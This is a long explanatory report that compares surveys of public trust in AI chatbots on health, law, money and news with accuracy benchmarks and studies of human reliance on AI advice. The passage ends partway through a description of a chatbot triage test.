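# Does public trust in AI match its accuracy in medicine, law, finance and news?

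## What trust and reliability mean and how they can be compared

People now ask chatbots about their health, their legal position, their money and the news. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are programs built on large language models that answer in ordinary language. Pollsters ask the public how far it trusts the answers. Separately, doctors, lawyers and computer scientists collect similar answers and mark them for accuracy. Judging whether public trust in AI matches its accuracy requires comparing the two sets of findings. A mismatch can lead people to act on a chatbot's mistakes or reject its good advice.

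Suppose 33% of people in a poll say they trust AI, and a chatbot answers 80% of test questions correctly. The 47-point difference is meaningless because 33% is a share of people and 80% is a share of answers. Even if everyone in the poll knew that the chatbot gets four in five answers right, some might consider that good enough to say they trust it, while others might want nineteen in twenty. The poll could then find that 33%, 5% or 90% of people trust AI, depending only on how demanding they are, without anyone having misjudged the chatbot. People can also misjudge a chatbot when the two figures match. If 80% of people trust a chatbot that is right 80% of the time, each of them may still believe that it never errs.

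Ranking the fields by trust and by accuracy, then comparing the two rankings, avoids part of the problem of comparing measures with different units. If people trusted chatbots more on law than on medicine, but examiners found them less accurate on law, the rankings of those two fields would be opposite. Even this comparison could mislead, because people may demand more of a medical answer than of a legal one before they say they trust it.

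### Trust, reliance, accuracy and reliability

Engineers studied trust in machines long before chatbots existed, because pilots and plant operators had to decide when to let an autopilot or a controller run by itself. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviewed that work and separated trust from reliance, a distinction later researchers still use. Lee and See define trust as the expectation that a machine or a person will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose by it. Trust in this sense is an attitude, while reliance is behaviour. Drawing on social psychology, they argue that beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to action if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent an operator who trusts a controller from using it, since the operator may have no time to switch it on or may decide that setting it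 up is more trouble than it is worth.

Trust in a chatbot is a person's belief that they can depend on its answers, which pollsters usually measure with a survey question. Reliance is acting on an answer, whether or not the person says they trust it. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with a bank adviser. A customer may follow the advice despite distrusting the adviser, because it seems the best option available, or may reject a particular recommendation despite trusting the adviser in general.

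*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a 2026 paper, compared participants' answers to a questionnaire about trusting and relying on an AI system with what they did with its advice. The two were related, with a correlation of 0.425, but the questionnaire accounted for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour, which makes it a poor basis for predicting what any one respondent will do. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and similarly concluded that trust ratings do not show whether people follow the right advice and refuse the wrong advice.

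AI performance also involves two separate quantities, the first of which is accuracy. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute, uses an international standard's definition of accuracy, which is roughly how close a result comes to the true value. A chatbot's paragraph seldom has one true value to compare it with, so accuracy becomes the share of answers that meet a stated standard on a stated set of questions. Both the standard and the questions affect the number. A marker who checks only whether the chatbot named the right illness will pass an answer that a stricter marker fails for citing a study that does not exist. (Researchers call a fabrication presented as real a hallucination.) The choice of questions can matter as much. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), rankings of AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answering questions,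 vary with the sample of tasks, the mix of difficulty and the judge.

Reliability is how dependably a system stays accurate across the questions, wordings and users it encounters in practice. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, divide it into four parts: whether repeated runs give the same result, whether performance holds up when a request is rephrased, whether the system can predict when it is likely to fail, and how bad the failures are. To score consistency, they take the success rate *p* for each task over repeated runs, compute (2*p* − 1)², and average the results over tasks. A chatbot that always gets the same 80 questions out of 100 right and the other 20 wrong has an accuracy of 80% and a consistency of 1. A chatbot with an 80% chance of getting each question right on every run also has an accuracy of 80%, but its consistency is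 0.6², or 0.36. Users can in principle learn which questions the first chatbot gets wrong, but the second chatbot's errors have no pattern to learn.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on general assistant tasks and a customer service simulation. Over those 24 months, accuracy rose quickly but reliability rose only slightly. The tests involved agents using tools, so the results do not apply directly to a chatbot answering a question about a rash, but they show that accuracy can rise without a matching rise in reliability.

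*Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) notes that some researchers use "trustworthiness" for a property of the system and others for a person's perception of it. A survey can measure only the perception.

### When trust fits the machine

Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, named the main problems in how people use automation. Misuse is relying on it too much, as when people stop monitoring a machine or let its output settle a decision it should only inform. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped. False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and they often occur because designers set the alarm threshold without considering how rare the danger is. Lee and See give examples of both misuse and disuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted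 off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

Over-reliance on a chatbot means following its wrong answers, and under-reliance means rejecting its right ones. Over-trust means believing an AI is more accurate than it is, and under-trust means believing it is less accurate than it is. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can lead to over-reliance. People who are inclined to trust automation do not always over-rely on it. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a complacency scale caught 53.4% of the automation's failures in one condition, against 18.7% for low scorers.

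Lee and See name three properties that make trust appropriate. *Calibration* is the match between a person's trust and the machine's capability. *Resolution* is how finely trust separates different levels of capability. Someone has poor resolution if they trust a chatbot that is right half the time almost as much as one that is right 95% of the time. *Specificity* is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or moment. Someone whose trust is highly specific might trust a chatbot to explain how a mortgage works but not to quote today's rates, and would reconsider after the company replaced the underlying model.

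A poll about "AI" reveals little about how people's trust differs between tasks, and there is some evidence that it doesn't differ much when they lack the knowledge to check the answers. In *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise* (Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves, 2024), 300 people judged a simulated AI's identifications of shapes or animals, some familiar (a cat, a triangle) and some obscure or invented. When the AI began to make mistakes on the familiar items, participants also agreed with it less on the unfamiliar ones, where they could not tell whether it was right. This is a sensible shortcut if accuracy on easy questions predicts accuracy on hard ones. If it does not, people may trust a chatbot on drug doses because it was right about recipes.

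Calibration, in its everyday sense, is agreement between how accurate people think a system is overall and how accurate it is. A person judging a single answer needs discrimination, the ability to tell an AI's right answers from its wrong ones. Rabanser and colleagues apply both ideas to a model's confidence in its own work. When a calibrated model reports 80% confidence, it succeeds 80% of the time. To score discrimination, they take every pair of one success and one failure and count how often the model was more confident about the success. In recent models, calibration has improved noticeably, while discrimination has improved on the study's customer-service tasks but not on its general ones. People can likewise be right about an AI's overall accuracy and still be unable to tell which of its answers are correct.

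### One hundred answers

Suppose an AI gives 100 answers, 80 of them right. Anna accepts 80 answers at random, which on average gives her 64 right answers and 16 wrong ones. Ben also accepts 80, but 76 of his are right and 4 are wrong. Measuring only how often they accept the AI's answers would show no difference between them. Both might also say, correctly, that the AI is right about 80% of the time, so both are perfectly calibrated. But only Ben's trust tracks accuracy from one answer to the next, because he accepts 95% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones, while Anna accepts 80% of each.

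Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, work out what this does to results when every question has two possible answers, so that rejecting the AI means choosing the alternative. For someone who cannot tell right from wrong, expected final accuracy is

*A* × *p* + (1 − *A*) × (1 − *p*),

where *p* is the AI's accuracy and *A* the share of its answers that the person accepts. Anna ends at 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. Ben keeps 76 right answers and correctly overturns 16 wrong ones, so he ends at 92%. By the same authors' formulas, people who accept 80 of these 100 answers can finish anywhere between 60% and 100%.

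Anna would have scored higher, at 80%, if she had accepted all of the AI's answers. The formula shows that when an AI is right more than half the time, a reviewer who cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones can at best match its accuracy. This is a problem for human oversight, sometimes a legal duty, in which a person reviews an AI's output and can correct or reject it. Ben's skill cannot always be learned, either. Schemmer and colleagues point out that people can spot systematic errors but not random ones, and if all of an AI's errors are random, the best policy is to follow it whenever it is more accurate on average than the person and to ignore it otherwise.

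### Measuring reliance case by case

Anna and Ben accept different answers, but even Ben's record is ambiguous, because he may have already known most of the answers and accepted the AI's whenever it agreed with him. To separate the AI's influence from agreement, Schemmer and colleagues ask each person to answer alone, then show them the AI's advice and let them revise their answer. The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, so there are eight possible sequences. Raees and Papangelis list these in a table with the labels that different researchers give them.

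| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Traditional label | Schemmer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted |
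| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not counted |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted |

Only the top four rows, where the person and the AI start out on different sides, show whom the person chose to believe. Schemmer and colleagues build two measures from them:

*Relative AI reliance* = (cases where the person began wrong, the AI was right, and the person switched to the right answer) ÷ (all cases where the person began wrong and the AI was right)

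*Relative self-reliance* = (cases where the person began right, the AI was wrong, and the person kept the right answer) ÷ (all cases where the person began right and the AI was wrong)

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance each run from 0 to 1. A person who always follows the AI's advice scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, and a person who never follows it scores the reverse. Scoring high on both requires telling correct advice from incorrect advice.

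To try out the measures, the researchers had 200 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a text classifier, an older kind of AI than today's chatbots. Participants who saw the advice without an explanation switched to it in only 29.59% of the cases where their first answer was wrong and the advice was right, which the researchers interpreted as severe under-reliance. When their first answer was right and the advice was wrong, they kept their answer in 71.87% of cases. The classifier was 86% accurate in general, but the researchers chose the 16 test reviews so that its advice was right on only half of them. Participants working alone got 55.5% right, so keeping their own answers was a reasonable policy on those reviews.

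A second group also saw which words had influenced the classifier. Their relative AI reliance rose to 38.87%, a statistically borderline result, while their relative self-reliance hardly changed. Their average trust rating was 4.40 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.45 without explanations, so the ratings did not reflect the change in behaviour.

Later work is less encouraging about explanations. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding them raised the share of cases that counted as appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on the layout of the advice. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and there was no sign that explanations helped them tell good advice from bad. When an AI is right more often than not, people can raise their overall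 score by accepting more of its advice, even if they are no better at spotting its errors.

A practical weakness of the two measures is that they require people to give an answer before they see the AI's. Schoeffer and colleagues object that in many real decisions nobody makes an independent judgement first, and that people who do commit to a guess may cling to it. The first objection is strong for chatbots, because someone who asks what a letter from a landlord means usually has no answer of their own.

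### The evidence that would settle the question

To compare trust with accuracy directly, researchers would need to measure both in the same unit and for the same answers. They would collect chatbot answers to real medical, legal, financial and news questions and have experts mark each one right or wrong. They would then show the answers, without the marks, to a representative sample of the public. Each person would say whether they thought each answer was right and how sure they were, and would estimate what share of the whole set was right. If people put the share at 90% and the experts put it at 80%, the public would be over-trusting the answers by ten percentage points. Comparing people's confidence in the right answers with their confidence in the wrong ones would show how well they tell the two apart, which is called discrimination. Recording what people would do next would measure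 their reliance on the answers.

Pareek and colleagues used a similar procedure. Their participants judged whether each identification of an animal in a photograph was accurate and rated their confidence from 1 to 100, though it is easier to establish the truth about an animal in a photograph than about a contract. Some experiments measure both perceived and actual accuracy on harder material. In any such study, researchers have to link each estimate to the person who gave it, because an average of 80% can come from a public in which half think the chatbot is always right and half expect it to be right 60% of the time.

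## What surveys say about trust in each domain

Pollsters usually ask how much people trust a chatbot, how confident they feel about it or how accurate they find it. They seldom ask people to estimate how many of its answers are right, and each polling organisation offers different answer options. No survey below covered trust in chatbots across all four domains with the same people, but some covered two or more. Those surveys are the best starting point, because someone who uses the word "trust" generously about one topic probably does so about others.

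### Several domains, the same respondents

*Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) reports the widest comparison, from an online survey of 2,002 adults in Britain for the Oxford Internet Institute in December 2025. Each person rated six sources of information, including AI chatbots, experts and social media, on two of six topics. The four possible answers ranged from "not at all" to "very much", with no neutral option.

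| Topic | Trust chatbots at least somewhat | Trust chatbots very much |
|---|---|---|
| Public services | 70.8% | 23.5% |
| Climate change | 69.8% | 24.4% |
| Legal matters | 69.0% | 18.7% |
| Health | 66.9% | 18.0% |
| Elections | 63.0% | 15.6% |
| Personal relationships | 37.6% | 9.7% |

The figure for relationships is far from the rest, perhaps because people do not think of marriage advice as accurate or inaccurate. The figures for the other five topics are within eight points of one another. About 650 people rated each topic, and even a perfectly random sample of that size would have a margin of error of nearly four points either way, so the two-point gap between law and health could easily be chance.

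The same respondents trusted experts, online search, and friends and family more than chatbots on every topic except climate change, where they trusted chatbots more than friends and family. They trusted chatbots more than newspapers and television, and far more than social media. These comparisons are more reliable than the percentages because respondents rated every source on the same scale.

American figures from the same month look very different. YouGov asked 1,287 US adults on 4 December 2025 whether they trusted AI in various industries. In health and personal care, 23% trusted it and 46% did not. In financial services, 19% did and 48% did not. AI fared best in leisure and entertainment, where 31% trusted it and 31% did not. But YouGov's question covered much more than chatbots. Someone who distrusts AI in finance may be thinking of the software that rejected their loan application,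 and may never have asked a chatbot about a pension.

An earlier American poll by KFF, a non-profit organisation that researches health policy, asked specifically about chatbots. Consumer chatbots were still new at the time, so the results are mainly of historical interest. The poll found that 54% of adults had at least "a fair amount" of trust in chatbots to give reliable information on practical tasks such as cooking and home maintenance, compared with 48% for technology, 29% for health and 19% for politics. The range is wide partly because the list includes cooking, where mistakes do little harm and the cook soon notices them.

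In both KFF's American poll and the British poll, respondents trusted chatbots less on politics or elections than on health, by ten points and four points respectively. Trust differed more between the polls than between the topics, with a gap of 38 points on health and 44 points on politics and elections.

The order of the domains also changes with the question. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of data on AI, includes a survey of 5,410 US adults that the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, ran in August 2024. Pew asked whether AI would have a positive impact on various areas of life over the next 20 years. Medical care ranked highest of the ten areas, with 44% expecting a positive impact, compared with 19% for criminal justice and 10% for the news people get. Yet health comes close to the bottom of YouGov's list of industries where Americans trust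 AI. These results are compatible, because someone can expect AI to help discover drugs and still not want its opinion on their own symptoms.

Given these limits, the surveys support only a few comparisons between the four domains. People in Britain trust chatbots about equally on medicine and law. Americans' trust in AI is four points lower in finance than in health care. Nobody in these polls rated chatbots on news alongside the other domains, but the low figures for politics and people's low hopes for AI's effect on news suggest that trust would be lower for news than for medicine.

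### Why health figures run from 18% to 76%

Health has the most polls of the four domains, so it is the best place to see how much survey method matters. *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?* (Pasquini, Stocking and colleagues, 2026) describes a Pew survey of 5,111 US adults from October 2025. About four in ten said they got health information from chatbots at least rarely, and Pew asked only those people how accurate it was. Of that group, 18% called it extremely or very accurate, 58% somewhat accurate, and 23% not too accurate or not at all accurate.

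Among these users, 18% rate chatbot health information highly and 76% find it at least somewhat accurate. A newspaper could truthfully report either figure, though they differ by 58 points. The choice of cutoff also explains much of the apparent disagreement with Britain. Enock and Margetts's headline figure of 66.9% counts everyone who trusts chatbots "somewhat" or more. If only the "very much" replies count, their figure for health is 18.0%, the same as Pew's. The match is partly luck, since Pew's 18% combines two replies and comes only from people who use chatbots for health. Still, the two polls, which seem to describe a trusting country and a sceptical one, give similar results when both count only the strongest replies.

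| Survey | Who answered | What they said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasquini and colleagues | US adults who get health information from chatbots | It is extremely or very accurate | 18% |
| YouGov | US adults | They trust AI in health and personal care | 23% |
| KFF | US adults | They have at least a fair amount of trust in chatbots for reliable health information | 29% |
| KFF | US adults | They are very or somewhat confident that chatbots' health information is accurate | 36% |
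| Enock and Margetts | UK adults on an online panel | They trust chatbots on health at least somewhat | 67% |
| Pasquini and colleagues | US adults who get health information from chatbots | It is at least somewhat accurate | 76% |

KFF's two rows show the effect of wording most clearly, because both come from the same poll. When KFF asked about trust, 29% gave a favourable answer, compared with 36% when it asked about confidence in accuracy. It is impossible to say how much of the seven-point difference comes from the change of noun and how much from the change in answer options. People may find it easier to say they are "somewhat confident" than to say they have "a fair amount" of trust.

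Offering a neutral option also affects the results. In YouGov's poll, 31% of Americans neither trusted nor distrusted AI in health care, while the British survey didn't offer that choice. This difference cannot explain the whole gap between the two countries. If all of those undecided Americans had chosen trust, the US figure would have risen from 23% to 54%, still well below the British figure of 67%.

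Enock and Margetts recruited through Prolific, a website where people sign up for studies and places are filled first come, first served. The sample matched the UK population on age, gender and region, but 59% had a degree and 89% rated their digital skills as good or very good. In the sample, 93% had used a chatbot and about 68% used one at least weekly, compared with 58% and 35% in an Ipsos study for the BBC that Enock and Margetts cite. They caution that their rates of use are unlikely to hold for the country as a whole.

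Heavy users trust chatbots more, so a sample full of them will push the trust figures up as well. A rough calculation shows by how much. According to Enock and Margetts, regular users had 3.64 times the odds of trusting chatbots on health that other people had. Odds are the number of people who trust for every one who does not, so this is a smaller difference than "3.64 times more likely" would suggest. Given the make-up of the sample and the overall 66.9%, it works out at about 76% of regular users and 47% of everyone else. In a population where 35% are regular users, those two rates would produce an overall figure of

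0.35 × 76% + 0.65 × 47% ≈ 57%.

This calculation is approximate, because the odds ratio already adjusts for age, gender, education and politics, and people on Prolific who rarely use chatbots may differ from people elsewhere who rarely use them. But it suggests that the unusual sample added about ten points. The corrected figure is still 28 points above KFF's 29%, and differences in wording, country and date must account for most of that gap.

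Trust among Pew's respondents also varies with how often they use chatbots. Among those who get health information from chatbots often or extremely often, 45% call it highly accurate, compared with 13% of those who do so sometimes or rarely. The frequent users are only 7% of US adults, but they are about one in six of those who get health information from chatbots, which raises the share of that whole group who call it highly accurate from 13% to 18%. Frequent users also have the most opportunities to act on a wrong answer.

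People consult chatbots even when they don't consider them very accurate. In Pew's survey, 18% of those who got health information from chatbots called it highly accurate, while 48% called it highly convenient to get and 41% highly easy to understand. Among people who get health information from doctors and other health care providers, 65% rated it highly accurate, and 48% of people who use health websites such as WebMD said the same about information from those sites.

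Many people also doubt their ability to check what a chatbot tells them. In KFF's poll, 42% of adults were at least somewhat confident that they could tell true information from false when it came from a chatbot, and 57% were not. Among people who had used AI, only 49% were confident. This is the closest these polls come to measuring discrimination, but it measures only people's beliefs about their own ability, which may be wrong.

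### Money

For finance, Gallup's survey question comes closest to asking about competence. Kemp, in *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance*, reports that Gallup asked adults how much confidence they had in various sources' expertise in managing money. Only 3% of Americans had a great deal of confidence in AI, and no more than three in ten had at least some. For financial advisers, about a quarter had a great deal of confidence and 79% had at least some. Gallup partnered on the study with Edward Jones, which employs financial advisers and so has an interest in such a result, but the gap is too wide for that to explain it.

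YouGov asked about AI in the finance industry, so Americans who said they distrust it might have meant only that they don't want banks handing their accounts to algorithms. Gallup asked people to judge AI's expertise, and they still rated it low. However, people use AI for financial guidance more than that low confidence would suggest. Of Americans who had sought financial guidance in the past year, 18% had used AI and 32% had used a professional adviser, a much narrower gap than the one in confidence.

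Among people seeking financial guidance, 21% of those Gallup classed as financially stressed used AI, compared with 15% of those it classed as financially fulfilled. Only 14% of the stressed group used professional advisers, compared with 60% of the fulfilled group. Cost may explain the difference. If so, some people use AI for financial advice because they cannot afford the source they trust more, and their use of it is weak evidence of how good they think it is.

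### Law

Fewer polls cover law. The most detailed recent study, *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues, 2026), measured whether people think the benefits of using AI outweigh the risks, which is close to trust but distinct from it. In June 2025, 488 Germans read a story about a tenant and a landlord who each consult an AI about their rights, fail to agree, and go to court, where another AI settles the dispute without a human judge. Participants then rated their agreement that the benefits outweigh the risks on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.29 for legal consultation and 3.28 for settling the dispute, both slightly more favourable than the midpoint.

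Acceptance of this kind can exceed trust, since a tenant could think that a chatbot often gets the law wrong and still prefer its free advice to none. The same people averaged 2.92, just below the midpoint, on three statements about whether AI recommendations in general are trustworthy, fair and unbiased. The difference between 2.92 and 3.29 is small and the questions are not strictly comparable, but it is at least a reason not to read the 3.29 as a trust score. The 3.29 also cannot confirm or contradict the finding that 69% of British respondents trust chatbots on legal matters.

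The two tasks got almost identical ratings, which is odd because one AI only advises while the other replaces a judge. In YouGov's polls, 31% of Americans trusted AI at least somewhat to make recommendations or provide information, but only 18% trusted it to make decisions or take actions. The German participants may have rated the two tasks similarly because a rental dispute is a fairly low-stakes case, or because they rated both straight after reading the same story.

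Kieslich and colleagues also asked participants to describe the risks in their own words. For legal consultation, the most common worry was that the AI would make mistakes or give vague answers, followed by doubts about its knowledge, such as whether it knew the applicable laws, and then the lack of a human who could judge the case with some empathy. The main benefits they saw were help with procedure, such as drafting letters and setting out the options, followed by savings of time and money. Few expected better or more neutral decisions. These German participants mostly hoped legal AI would be convenient, and Americans who ask chatbots about their health similarly rate them higher for convenience than for accuracy.

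### News

The largest source on news is the Digital News Report, an annual international survey. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news*, from the 2026 edition, reports that 20% of people globally trust news from AI chatbots. Trust in news in general is also low, with 37% saying they trust most news most of the time.

The 20% average combines the 44% of chatbot users who trust the news they get from chatbots with the 17% of non-users who trust it. For the average to be 20%, about 11% of respondents must be users, which is close to the 10% who use chatbots for news each week. The 20% therefore mostly reflects the opinion of people who don't use the chatbots. It is a fair measure of chatbots' reputation as a news source, but a poor guide to how readily people who get news from a chatbot will believe it.

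In the same chapter, 4% of respondents across 27 countries and territories say they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source, compared with 19% for search engines and 17% for social media. The 4% is a share of all respondents, not just chatbot users, and only 9% of respondents use chatbots for news. Dividing 4% by 9% suggests that about 44% of those users click through always or often. Because both figures are rounded, the true share could be anywhere from 37% to 53%.

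These are self-reports, and people tend to overstate habits that sound responsible, but their reasons for clicking are still informative. The most common reason on every platform was wanting more detail. Chatbot users gave this reason less often (51%) than search users (59%) or social media users (60%), and they were more likely to say they wanted to verify the news or find out more about the source. So at least some people who use chatbots for news treat the answers as something to check.

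People also see AI answers above ordinary web search results, without choosing to use a chatbot. YouGov's *Do the British public trust search engine AI summaries?* reports a February 2025 poll of 2,001 British adults, in which 42% considered these summaries trustworthy and 35% did not. The 42% is about twice the global share of people who trust chatbots for news. However, the summaries cover every kind of query, not just news, and people may trust them partly because they appear in a search engine, since British respondents to Enock and Margetts's survey generally trusted search more than chatbots.

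Trust also varies by brand. In a six-country Reuters Institute survey in 2025, summarised by the Social Science Research Council, 29% of people said they trusted ChatGPT, 18% Gemini and 12% Microsoft's Copilot. Most other brands scored below 10%, largely because few people had heard of them. A low trust score can therefore reflect unfamiliarity with a product as well as doubts about it.

### Users and non-users

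People who use chatbots more also trust them more in every domain where pollsters have compared use and trust. Enock and Margetts found that regular use was by far the strongest predictor of trust on all six of their topics, with odds ratios from 3.27 for elections to 4.54 for legal matters. In KFF's poll, 36% of people who had used AI trusted chatbots on health, compared with 29% of all adults. These figures imply that only about 17% of people who had never used AI trusted them.

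This has at least three possible explanations, and a survey taken at a single moment cannot distinguish between them. People may try chatbots, find the answers good, and come to trust them. People who already trusted chatbots may be the ones who started using them, which is the explanation the Reuters Institute favours for news, because asking a chatbot about the news is still a deliberate choice. Or people who caught a chatbot in a bad mistake may have stopped using it, leaving the satisfied users to answer the survey. Only the first explanation would mean that users' trust rests on a fair sample of a chatbot's answers. Under the third, their trust would be too high because the people with reason to object have left.

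The German study is a partial exception. Kieslich and colleagues found that how often people used generative AI did not predict whether they thought its benefits in law outweighed its risks, after controlling for how trustworthy, fair and unbiased they thought AI was. But if using AI persuades people that it is fair, controlling for those views may hide an effect of use.

Differences in use may also explain why two surveys seem to disagree about age. Gallup found that confidence in AI's financial expertise falls with age, from 36% of American millennials to 15% of baby boomers. In Britain, Enock and Margetts found the opposite for elections, law and health, where each extra decade of age went with 12% to 14% higher odds of trusting a chatbot. The British result compares people who use chatbots about equally often, while Gallup's compares whole generations, and younger Americans use AI for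 financial guidance far more. Older people may trust AI less as a group because fewer of them use chatbots, but trust it slightly more than younger people who use chatbots as often. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the surveys also cover different countries and topics.

Over-trust is the more pressing problem among users, because they are the ones who might act on a wrong answer. Non-users who trust AI too little miss whatever help it would have given them. An average across the whole public mixes these two risks, and it can change as the share of users grows even if neither group's opinions have changed.

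### What people have in mind when they say "trust"

People who say they do not much trust a chatbot on health may think it gets things wrong. They may also worry that the company behind it wants to sell them something, that it will keep a record of their symptoms, or that nobody will be held responsible if its advice does harm. Accuracy tests can check only the first of these, the doubt about competence. A person with the other three worries could distrust even a chatbot that never made a mistake, and their distrust would not be miscalibrated.

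In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI and found the same ambiguity throughout. The studies used the word "trust" more than 100 times each on average, although only about a tenth were specifically about trust. The word referred to the reliability of a system, confidence in institutions and confidence in developers, among other things. They suggest that trust in a diagnostic AI may come partly from trust in the health service that uses it. That link does not seem to hold everywhere. In the German study, people who thought their country's legal system was fair were no more inclined than others to accept AI in legal disputes.

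Three-quarters of Pew's respondents said it was extremely or very important that the people who supply their health information have relevant medical training, and 73% said the same about being open about conflicts of interest. If people apply the same standards to chatbots, a company could make its model much more accurate on medical questions and still not meet the standard on conflicts of interest.

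Some pollsters ask about privacy separately. The *AI Index* includes a 2025 Ipsos poll of 23,216 adults in 30 countries, in which 48% trusted that companies using AI would protect their personal data and 55% trusted AI not to discriminate or show bias against any group of people. A general question about "trust in AI" would combine these opinions, and the answers wouldn't show how much each contributed.

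Accountability is especially complicated for news, because a chatbot often names the outlet it took a story from. In Ipsos' *Generative AI and Audiences*, the study for the BBC mentioned above, 43% of UK adults said they would be more likely to trust the use of AI in news if someone had checked the facts in its output. Normally, nobody checks a chatbot's answer to a live question before the user reads it.

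The BBC also surveyed about 2,000 people in the UK on who should be responsible for mistakes in AI answers. Ponsford (2025) reported in *AI companies steal publisher traffic then undermine trust by getting answers wrong* that 36% said AI providers should ensure the quality of the answers, and 31% said the government or regulators should set and enforce rules. But 23% thought news providers should carry responsibility for content associated with their name, even when an AI summary had introduced the error. When asked more directly, 35% agreed that the news source should be held responsible for errors in AI-generated news. A chatbot's mistake may lower these people's trust in the newspaper or broadcaster it names, and a survey about trust in chatbots would not measure that effect.

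## How accurate AI is on medical questions

Most of the Americans in Pew's survey who get health information from chatbots consider it at least somewhat accurate, though far fewer rate its accuracy highly. How well the evidence supports their view depends on the kind of test. Researchers have given chatbots exam questions, graded their replies in health conversations, asked them how urgently hypothetical patients need care, watched members of the public use them, and run trials in clinics. Each of these tests is closer to ordinary use than the one before, and leaves more room for error between the model's medical knowledge and the patient's actions.

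### Exams and marked conversations

Chatbots easily pass medical licensing exams, according to a GP who worked on the Oxford experiment described below and wrote about it in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*. But exam questions present the relevant facts in clinical language, while a doctor has to get those facts out of the patient. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients in which doctors' diagnoses from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the accepted diagnosis in 66 cases, so most of the information they needed was available before any tests, once someone had asked for it.

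HealthBench, which OpenAI introduced in 2025, tests models on 5,000 realistic health conversations rather than exam questions. Doctors wrote a marking scheme for each conversation, listing what a good reply should contain and avoid, and a language model marks the replies. The score is the share of available points, so a score of 57 does not mean 57% of the replies were right. A reply can lose points for failing to ask how long a fever has lasted even if every sentence in it is true, and it can still earn most of its points with one dangerous error.

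OpenAI reports that GPT-4o, a 2024 model also used in the Oxford experiment, scored 32.0% on HealthBench, and that o3, a later reasoning model, scored 59.8%. In June 2026 the GPT-5.6 models scored about 56 to 57 on the leaderboard in LLMReference's *HealthBench*. The two sets of scores are not comparable because the leaderboard adjusts for the length of replies, as longer ones tend to score higher.

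A successor, HealthBench Professional, has 525 cases drawn from clinical work. In about a third of them, doctors were trying to make the models fail. Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026), who built it for OpenAI, also had doctors answer every case, each in their own specialty, with web access and no time limit. The best system, a version of ChatGPT for clinicians, scored higher than the doctors. It scored 59, according to Wizwand's *Clinical Reasoning on HealthBench Professional*, a leaderboard from May 2026. GPT-5.4 without the clinical product scored 48.1, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 43.8.

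OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a similar comparison for GPT-5.5 Instant, a model available to free users. One group of doctors wrote replies to representative health conversations, and another group compared them with the model's. Across 3,500 reviewed replies, the second group rated the model's higher than the doctors' and found that the model less often missed a warning sign or failed to ask for needed context. OpenAI also reported that the share of live health replies with at least one flagged factual problem had fallen by 71% in two months. It did not give the share itself, so the fall could have been from 10% to 2.9%, or from 1% to 0.29%.

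OpenAI sells the product it tested, so an independent result would be stronger evidence. But the judges were doctors, and the doctors whose replies they compared with the model's had far more time than a real appointment allows. By mid-2026, there is fairly good evidence that a leading chatbot can write a reply as good as a doctor's when the conversation contains the necessary information.

### How urgently someone needs care

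People often use AI to help decide whether to see a doctor. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of patient-facing chatbots, cites a 2026 KFF poll in which 41% of people who used AI for health information said a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to see a provider. Triage means deciding what level of care a patient needs and how soon. Under-triage is recommending less urgent care than the patient needs, and over-triage is recommending more urgent care than the patient needs.

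The best-known test of chatbot triage is *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health tool, between 9 and 11 January 2026, days after its launch, when it ran on the model gpt-5-mini. They wrote 30 scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and the other with added findings such as blood tests and vital signs. Three of the researchers, all doctors, independently set the right level of care for each of the 60 versions and agreed closely.

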